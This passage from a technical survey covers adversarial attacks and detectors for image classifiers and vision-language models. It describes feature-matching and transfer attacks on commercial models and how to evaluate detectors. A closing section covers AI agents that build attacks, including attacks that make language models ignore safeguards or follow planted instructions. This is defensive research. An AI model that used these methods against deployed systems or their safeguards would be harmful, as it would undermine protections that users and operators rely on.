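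$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\notin k}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(h_k(x+\delta),0\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x),1\big)\Big]$$

$\theta_k$ are the detector's weights, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $L$ is the cross-entropy. At every training step, PGD searches for the change that best makes an image of another class pass as class $k$, and the detector then learns to reject the changed image.

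A real attacker would also have to make the classifier output label $k$. Training leaves out this condition, which gives the simulated attacker more freedom, so the training loss is an upper bound on the loss a real attacker could cause. How reliable this bound is depends on how well PGD finds the worst change.

The detector for class $k$ trains on altered images of other classes but only unaltered images of class $k$. It learns to give low scores to altered images of other classes, but not to keep its score high when an attacker alters an image of class $k$. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this asymmetry is a weakness, and suggest that training every detector on altered versions of every image might produce a more robust defence.

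Yin and colleagues first attacked individual detectors. On MNIST, the first two detectors in each of the four systems the team built kept an AUC above 0.995. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of 8/255, the first two had AUCs of about 0.92 and 0.95. Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 500 changed these scores by less than 0.01, so the results do not seem to depend on the attack being weak.

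Yin and colleagues combined the detectors in the two ways described earlier. An ordinary classifier assigns the label in the integrated version, while the detectors assign it in the generative version. When the researchers attacked the generative version with larger perturbation bounds than in training, the altered images showed visible features of the attacker's target class, much as in the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues.

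The improved attacks by Tramèr and colleagues, which did not use matching, reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for the integrated version and from 55% to 37% for the generative one. In these figures, a rejected adversarial image counts as a success for the defence.

Tramèr and colleagues doubt that anyone could push the figures much lower. Doubling the number of steps and starting each attack from ten random points lowered them by only one more percentage point. The detectors are also simple networks that show none of the usual signs of useless gradients. So the generative version withstands attacks on more than a third of images, unlike the detectors that matching defeated completely.

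The 37% is still not a good result for detection. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained in 2017 kept 46% accuracy at the same bound without any detector, and newer ones keep far more. The 37% also fits Tramèr's proof that robust detectors yield robust classifiers at half the bound, because it would imply a classifier with 37% accuracy at 4/255, which is not unusual.

Yin and colleagues trained the generative version on MNIST for a bound of 0.3 and found that it still resisted attacks at 0.4. Their comparison model, an adversarially trained classifier, mislabelled 8% of attacked images at 0.3 and 94% at 0.4. These results come from the detectors' creators, who used the weaker attack.

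Matching would probably do no better against the generative version than the attacks Tramèr and colleagues used. Those attacks had to raise one detector's score above the others and past a threshold. Matching a target would be a stricter task, because all ten scores would have to take particular values within the same bound.

The defence takes a lot of computation because it needs a network for every class, which Yin and colleagues call a major drawback. On Restricted ImageNet they trained only one detector, for dogs.

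### Measurements outside the copied layer

The integrated version poses another obstacle because its detectors take the pixels as input and have their own activations, which the classifier's logits do not determine. When Yin and colleagues attacked only the classifier on MNIST, the integrated version detected every adversarial image. Matching a target's logits in the classifier would work no better, because that loss does not include the detectors.

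An attacker who knows what else the detector measures can add it to the loss:

$$\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x_t)\rVert_2^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\,\lVert\psi_j(x')-\psi_j(x_t)\rVert_2^2$$

Each $\psi_j$ is another list of numbers to match, such as the activations of an earlier layer or a second network, or a set of pixel statistics. Each needs a usable gradient, which for the steganalysis detector meant replacing its counts with a smooth approximation. Each also needs a weight $\lambda_j$, so matching loses one of its advantages over a joint loss, that of having no weights to choose.

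All the terms must share one perturbation bound. How much this weakens the attack depends on whether the same pixel changes help with both tasks. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixel values, each of which can change by at most 8. Raising any value by 1 moves the classifier's output and a second network's output by 0.01 each, up or down depending on the pixel. An attack on the classifier alone can raise its output by 1,000 × 0.01 × 8 = 80.

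Suppose the attacker has to raise the outputs of both networks, but only half of the 1,000 pixel values can be changed in a direction that raises both. Changing those 500 values can raise each output by 40. Changing any other value raises one output but lowers the other by the same amount, so the two increases can add up to at most 80. The attacker could therefore easily raise either output alone by 50, but could not raise both by 50. If 80% of the values could raise both outputs, each output could rise by 64 and the attack would succeed.

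Two networks with similar training may often agree, which would explain why adding a second network does not always help. For example, when Carlini and Wagner attacked a separate detector network in 2017, they needed only slightly larger changes to the images to evade it.

Yin and colleagues measured how large the changes had to be before every adversarial image passed a detector that rejects 5% of natural images. On MNIST, the average change was 5.65 for their best detectors and 3.68 for the best of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 1.5 and 1.1. The increase is modest, and the true figures are probably lower, since Tramèr and colleagues later found stronger attacks.

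A classifier's earlier layers are harder to copy than its later ones, as Sabour and colleagues found on Caffenet. An attacker who copies only a late layer leaves the early activations close to those of the source image. A detector could look for disagreement between the layers, such as early activations typical of a cat and late activations typical of a dog. That would be harder to evade than a test of the late layer alone, provided natural images rarely show the same disagreement.

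### Matching on a substitute network

An attacker who lacks the classifier's weights cannot compute its activations or their gradients. Attackers usually get around this by making the image on a substitute network whose weights they have, then submitting it to the real classifier. The feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues misled other networks about half of the time, but usually didn't make them give the target's label.

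*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich et al., 2019) introduced a feature-matching attack designed to transfer between networks. The attack moves the source image's activations at one layer of the substitute network towards the target image's. The choice of layer strongly affected whether the resulting image also worked on another network.

Two networks with the same design can have very different internal representations if their training starts from different weights. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time. Attacks on commercial systems have since exceeded that rate.

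### Attacks on commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about pictures. A neural network called an image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, which a language model uses to write the answer. Companies do not publish the encoders of their commercial models, but anyone can download CLIP, a family of encoders trained on pairs of images and captions, and use it as a substitute.

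Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced an attack of this kind called M-Attack. It repeats the following steps, usually 300 times:

1. Cut a random crop from the altered source image, covering at least half of it, and enlarge the crop to full size.
2. Do the same with the target image.
3. Compute the representations of both crops with three different CLIP encoders.
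4. Change the source's pixels slightly to increase the average cosine similarity between the two representations, and clip the result to the perturbation bound.

Matching whole images instead of crops gave the highest similarity on the substitute models and the lowest success rate on the commercial ones. A closer match is nearly always better in a white-box attack, but a very close match on a substitute may depend on details of that one network, which cropping helps to prevent.

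To measure success, the researchers had the commercial model describe both the altered image and the target, then had a language model rate how similar the descriptions were. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. With a bound of 16, twice the usual one, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of 100 image pairs against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 78% against Gemini 2.0, but only 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPT-4o, the rate fell to 82% with a bound of 8 and 26% with a bound of 4.

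Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack's steps worked against each other. The gradients from two successive crops were almost unrelated, even where the crops overlapped. Their improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradient over ten crops, adds two pictures similar to the target as further targets, and uses four CLIP encoders. Its success rates on newer models were:

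| Model | Bound 4 | Bound 8 | Bound 16 | Bound 16, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The first three columns come from 100 pairs and are only rough. In another comparison with 100 pairs and a bound of 16, the attack succeeded 76% of the time on GPT-6 Luna, instead of 58%, and 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

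Newer models are not reliably harder to attack. The original M-Attack succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-5 but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra. Against Claude, its success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues do not identify the cause. A change of image encoder could explain both shifts, if GPT's encoder became less like CLIP and Claude's became more like it.

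Results with different substitutes fit this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues added two encoders from outside the CLIP family, success on the three GPT-6 models rose by 7 to 14 percentage points. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also attributes the weaker results of simple transfer attacks on commercial models to the larger difference between the substitute and the model under attack.

An adversarially trained encoder is hard to match in a white-box attack but may be a good substitute. The attack on image encoders in *VEAttack* (2025) transferred much better when it used a robust CLIP encoder instead of an ordinary one. On one test against another model, the attack scored 35.35%, compared with 27.84% for a method built specifically for transfer. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, changes that moved a robust network's representation tended to add features that people recognise.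 Other networks probably respond to those features too, which may explain the better transfer.

### Would a detector catch the transferred images?

The main experiments with M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 did not include a detector that could reject an image, so their high success rates against commercial models do not show that transferred images would evade such a detector.

Copies made using substitute encoders may do worse than white-box copies, because the attacker can measure the distance to the target only on the substitutes, and the distance in the real encoder may be much larger. Models' descriptions of the altered images also suggest this. People had written down a few keywords for each target, and the description of the altered image contained all of them in only 20% of cases for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This is weak evidence, because a model may also leave out keywords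 when it describes the target itself.

Zhao and colleagues did test two ways of cleaning an image before a model receives it, on older models and with M-Attack-V2. One was JPEG compression. The other was DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The attack's success rates were:

| Model | No cleaning | JPEG | DiffPure, light | DiffPure, heavy |
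|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 72% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 | 67% | 68% | 20% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 97% | 82% | 56% | 8% |

Heavy cleaning stops the attack almost completely, but it comes close to generating a new image, so it may also remove details a user wants to ask about. A defender could instead use the cleaning as a detector and reject images whose description changes afterward. The attack in this test did not account for the cleaning. An attacker who did could average over it, as Tramèr and colleagues averaged over noise when they matched logits.

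The same paper tested people as detectors. Participants looked at 50 images, half of them altered, and had to identify the altered ones. With a bound of 16, they spotted 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the unaltered ones. With a bound of 8, they spotted 27.4% and wrongly flagged 6.9%.

OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture while reasoning, sometimes detected the changes as well. In some responses it described the central area as uncertain and enlarged it, but its final answer was still close to what the target image showed. The attack succeeded on o3 98% of the time.

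## Testing whether a detector withstands matching attacks

A matching attack may fail because the detector is robust, or because the attacker chose a poor target, matched features at the wrong layer or stopped too early. Evaluators have to distinguish between these explanations and measure results in a way that allows comparison with other defences.

### What counts as a success

The tester first sets the detector's threshold on natural images used for nothing else in the test, then keeps it fixed. The false positive rate on new images can still differ a little from the target. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) set a detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on 5,000 images and measured 5.58% on another 5,000. On natural images of a noticeably different kind, the detector rejected too many until they reset the threshold.

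An attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the altered image and the detector accepts it. Bryniarski and colleagues use SR@5 for the share of images that meet both conditions when the detector's false positive rate is 5%. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that the classifier mislabelled 94% of the images and the detector caught none of them, or that the classifier mislabelled all of them and the detector caught 6%.

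Other measures don't fully show how often an attack succeeds. Vashagh and Razavi-Far collected 1,000 adversarial images that had already fooled the classifier and reported that their verifier let 57% through. This figure excludes attempts that failed to change the label, so the success rate per attempt may be lower. An AUC covers all thresholds, so it doesn't give the success rate at any particular one.

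### A count for 1,000 images

Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 natural test images correctly, and the detector, set to a false positive rate of 5%, rejects 47 of those. The system handles the remaining 893 correctly, and the tester attacks them with a bound of 8/255. For each image, the attack copies the logits of one natural image from another class. The invented results are:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
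|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 560 | 240 |
| Correct label | 60 | 33 |

The success rate is 560 out of 893, or 62.7%. Someone who looked only at the classifier would report that the attack worked on 89.6% of images. The system's robust accuracy is the share of all 1,000 images that it handles correctly both with and without the attack, where rejecting an altered image counts as correct. That share is (893 − 560)/1,000, or 33.3%. The success rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with this many images, but the margin would be more than 9 points with only 100.

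A white-box attacker can run the detector and keep any attempt that passes, so an image counts as broken if at least one attempt on it succeeds. More attempts might change the result like this:

| Attempts on each image | Images broken | Success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of one target | 560 | 62.7% | 33.3% |
| Logits of five targets | 710 | 79.5% | 18.3% |
| Logits and last hidden layer of five targets | 760 | 85.1% | 13.3% |
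| The same, with ten times as many steps | 830 | 92.9% | 6.3% |

If the defence uses randomness, the tester should score the chosen image on a fresh run. Otherwise an image that passed once by luck would count as a success.

The last row comes from checking whether the matching loss had converged. After the third row, 133 images remain unbroken. Suppose 90 of them are still more than half the original distance from the target, and the other 43 match it closely but the detector rejects them anyway. The optimiser may have failed on the 90, and in this example extra steps break 70 of them. More steps will not help with the 43, so the tester should instead look for something that the detector measures and the attack has not copied.

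### Results at larger bounds

The tester then repeats the attack at several perturbation bounds. Any image allowed under a small bound is also allowed under a larger one, so a success rate that falls as the bound grows suggests a fault in the attack. At a bound of 255/255, the attacker could turn the source into the target image itself, so a working attack should succeed whenever the detector accepts the target. If the success rate levels off well below the share of targets the detector accepts, something is probably blocking the gradient.

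Testing two detectors at a single perturbation bound can also rank them wrongly. Yun and colleagues ran orthogonal projected gradient descent against their own detector and an earlier one called BEYOND, at a 5% false positive rate. At a bound of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), BEYOND had a robust accuracy of 88.4%, compared with 75.4% for the newer detector. At 8/255, BEYOND's robust accuracy fell to 13.8%, below the newer detector's 33.7%.

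The result of a test also depends on how it limits changes to an image. On CIFAR-10, the verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far let through 57% of attacked images when each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, but 96% when the whole change could have a Euclidean length of up to 3. The second limit allowed larger changes, because a change within 8/255 has a length of at most 1.7 on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, whose images have 96 by 96 pixels, a change within 8/255 can have a length of 5.2. There the verifier let through 51% of images under the 8/255 limit and only 38% under the length limit of 3.

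### Why AutoAttack missed detectors

AutoAttack has been a standard test for robust classifiers since Croce and Hein released it in 2020. It runs several attacks without manual tuning, searching for images that the classifier mislabels but not for ones that also evade a detector. Bryniarski and colleagues wrote that automated attacks like this are generally difficult to apply to detectors.

A tester could merge the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class for rejected images, as Carlini and Wagner did. But an untargeted attack would then count a rejection as a success, because the extra class is also a wrong label. A targeted attack avoids this problem, though it still needs the detector's score to have a useful gradient and a suitable scale.

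Running AutoAttack on the classifier alone can make a detector look far better than it is. The detector by Yun and colleagues separated AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 images from natural ones with an AUC of 0.9999. When they also attacked the detector, nearly four in five attacks succeeded at a 5% false positive rate.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far used AutoAttack only to produce starting points, then ran 80 steps of PGD against both of their networks. This got 57.1% of CIFAR-10 images past the verifier, compared with 57.2% for PGD alone. The similar rates suggest that the starting point did not limit the attack, but they provide little evidence about attacks that use a different loss.

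### Defences that stop one attack

Tramèr and colleagues warn that for any known attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. An easy way to do this for matching is to round every pixel value to a multiple of 16 before classification. Plain matching would then have no useful gradient, but an attacker could get around the rounding with BPDA.

A check that uses a second, undefended network would often stop plain matching too, even if both networks were easy to attack together. Withstanding a matching attack is therefore only a minimum requirement for a detector.

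A test with only one type of attack could miss a defence's weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences and concluded that no single strategy would have been enough for all of them. They list changing the attack's objective, the category that includes feature adversaries, among the lessons from six of the defences. Their attacks on the other seven illustrate different points, such as attacking the whole defence at once or choosing a better optimiser.

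### Detection at ε and classification at ε/2

Because no list of attacks can be complete, a check that needs no attack at all is valuable. The proof by Tramèr provides one, because it turns a detector robust up to ε into a classifier robust up to ε/2. It uses the same robust accuracy as the count above, but over all possible attacks. A detector fails on an image $x$ if it mislabels or rejects $x$ itself, or if it accepts any altered version within ε under a wrong label. Write $R^{\varepsilon}_{\mathrm{det}}$ for the share of images on which it fails, and $R^{\varepsilon/2}_{\mathrm{clf}}$ for the share on which the derived classifier mislabels some version within ε/2. The theorem states that

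$$R^{\varepsilon/2}_{\mathrm{clf}} \le R^{\varepsilon}_{\mathrm{det}}$$

The derived classifier looks within ε/2 of its input for an image that the detector accepts, and guesses if it finds none. If the input is an original image altered by at most ε/2, any image the classifier finds lies within ε of the original. It finds none only if the detector rejects the original, which is a false positive. Every error of the classifier therefore corresponds to a failure of the detector. Similarly, in coding theory, a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

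The search makes the classifier impractical. Within 4/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. Tramèr argues that a robust classifier would be surprising even with unlimited computing time, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness and training data seems to be the scarcer resource. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but far less on new ones. The derived classifier uses no more data than the detector.

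Tramèr applies the check by adding the detector's false positive rate, its miss rate on adversarial images and the classifier's ordinary error rate. Subtracting the total from 100% gives a cautious estimate of the robust accuracy that a paper claims. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 4, which implies a robust accuracy of 56%. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of only 10% against changes half as long.

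Of two detectors that matching attacks defeated, the check correctly flagged only one. The reported results for the generative classifier by Li and colleagues implied 80% robust accuracy at about 13/255, where the best classifier reached 44%. The results for the noise test by Roth and colleagues looked plausible because they implied only 66% at 4/255, less than the best classifier's 79%, but matching noisy logits reduced the test's detection rate to zero. Passing the check is therefore no evidence that a detector works.

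Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields an equally impractical detector robust up to ε. Defences with mathematical guarantees closely fit this relation. One classifier guaranteed 39% robust accuracy against perturbations up to 4/255, and a detector guaranteed 37% up to 8/255.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

The detector by Yun and colleagues checks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers, which would remain if an attack matched only a late layer. Small networks trained on natural images reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. The first score rises when reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. A second score measures how much slight, learned transformations of the image change the classifier's output, relative to how much they change its hidden activations.

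The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 against orthogonal gradient descent and a joint loss. With perturbations of up to 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, the joint loss was the stronger attack and left a robust accuracy of 21% to 23%, depending on the weight. The defender could raise this to between 69% and 75%, but only by rejecting half of all natural images. These figures cover only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack.

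Changing the label and lowering the reconstruction score conflicted on 99.8% of the images examined. The median cosine between the two gradients was −0.76. At that angle, making one gradient orthogonal to the other by projection leaves a step only 42% of its progress, which may be one reason the orthogonal attack did worse.

The tests did not include matching attacks. To copy everything the detector uses, an attacker would have to match the earliest layer it uses, for the image and for each transformed copy, which is much harder than matching ten logits.

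Combined with an adversarially trained classifier, the same detector kept a robust accuracy of about 93%. This figure again leaves out images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, so it is less implausible than it sounds. If the classifier were right on 85% of natural images, Tramèr's method would give a robust accuracy of about 74% at 8/255. That would imply a classifier with 74% robust accuracy at 4/255, which is still below the 79% that the best classifier had reached by 2021.

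The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far is unusual because its training includes a mild form of matching. For each class, they pick up to 256 of the first classifier's activations that best separate natural from adversarial images. The training attack has to fool both the classifier and the verifier while bringing these activations close to the values typical of the target class. The matching term had a small weight, and removing it mainly affected accuracy on natural images.

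The tests included several attacks on the two networks' outputs, but not orthogonal gradient descent or an attack that copies a natural image's activations in the verifier. The reported rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 30% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 8/255. That is plausible, and well below the 75% that the most robust classifier reaches at the same bound without rejecting any images.

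Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) also built a detector for vision-language models, described in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. It uses a CLIP-style model to compare each image with 70 general text prompts about things such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, some of which measure how much the similarities shift when the image is slightly moved, blurred or changed in contrast. A small network then classifies these numbers.

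With one version of CLIP, the detector had an AUC of 0.99 against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. Against three attacks that took the detector into account, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.81 and 0.86 on STL-10. Tramèr's check cannot be applied to these results because they do not include a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

None of the attacks in that evaluation was a matching attack or used orthogonal gradients, though the detector seems vulnerable to matching. All 43 numbers in its profile come from the image encoder's outputs for the image and three transformed copies. An attacker who matched these four outputs to those of a natural image would reproduce the whole profile. M-Attack already does something similar by matching CLIP representations of random crops.

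*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses four measures of how far an image's representation in a vision-language model lies from those of natural images. It proves that, under its assumptions, adversarial images lie further on average from randomly chosen natural ones, and it reports that the method also withstands adaptive attacks. In their comparison, however, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked detectors based on the same four measures and found AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.75. A feature adversary would be a particularly relevant test because its representation is optimised to be close to that of a natural image.

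An attack that evades one detector based on distances between activations can also evade another. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested several of these detectors, each with a 5% false positive rate. An attack that lowered one detector's score also reduced the detection rate of a second detector on the same layer to 0%. Running several tests on the same activations may therefore add little protection.

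### AI agents that write attacks

Designing a new attack for every detector takes expert time, and AI agents can now do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 51 real implementations of published defences, including detectors. An agent gets a defence's code, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images. It breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half its original value. The benchmark also has 24 defences rewritten as exercises with clean, simple code.

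In March 2025, the best agent on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It broke 11 of the 51, or 21%, and 13 of the 24 exercises. The researchers had split the task into four steps, and its progress shows where it got stuck:

| Step | Real defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with repeated steps | 11 |

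No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have. When an agent could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was almost always a step without a gradient. Matching might have avoided some of these gradient failures in detectors, since it needs a gradient only from the classifier.

The scores had risen by July 2025, when Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported in the conference version of the paper that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and that several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures are a lower limit on what agents can do now. Some of the defences already had published attacks, which could have helped the agents, but in the team's March tests, giving a model the relevant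 attack paper did not noticeably raise its success rate.

Two papers go further, although they study language models rather than image detectors. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received a library of existing attack programs and repeatedly proposed, ran and revised new ones. The resulting algorithms beat more than 30 earlier methods at making language models ignore their safeguards or follow planted instructions. Without the library, the agents did much worse. *AutoDojo* (2026) automated attacks on ten defences against instructions hidden in the data that an AI agent reads. Five of the defences had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, but the automated attack got through four of those five.

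Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defence. They were right that tuning is necessary. A fixed program such as AutoAttack still misses defences that its designers did not foresee, and a weak defence can be built to stop any such program without stopping other attacks. But an AI agent can now do the tuning in place of a person, by reading a defence's code, writing an attack, checking the result and trying again. Agents using models from mid-2025 did this successfully for more than a third of the real defences in *AutoAdvExBench*.
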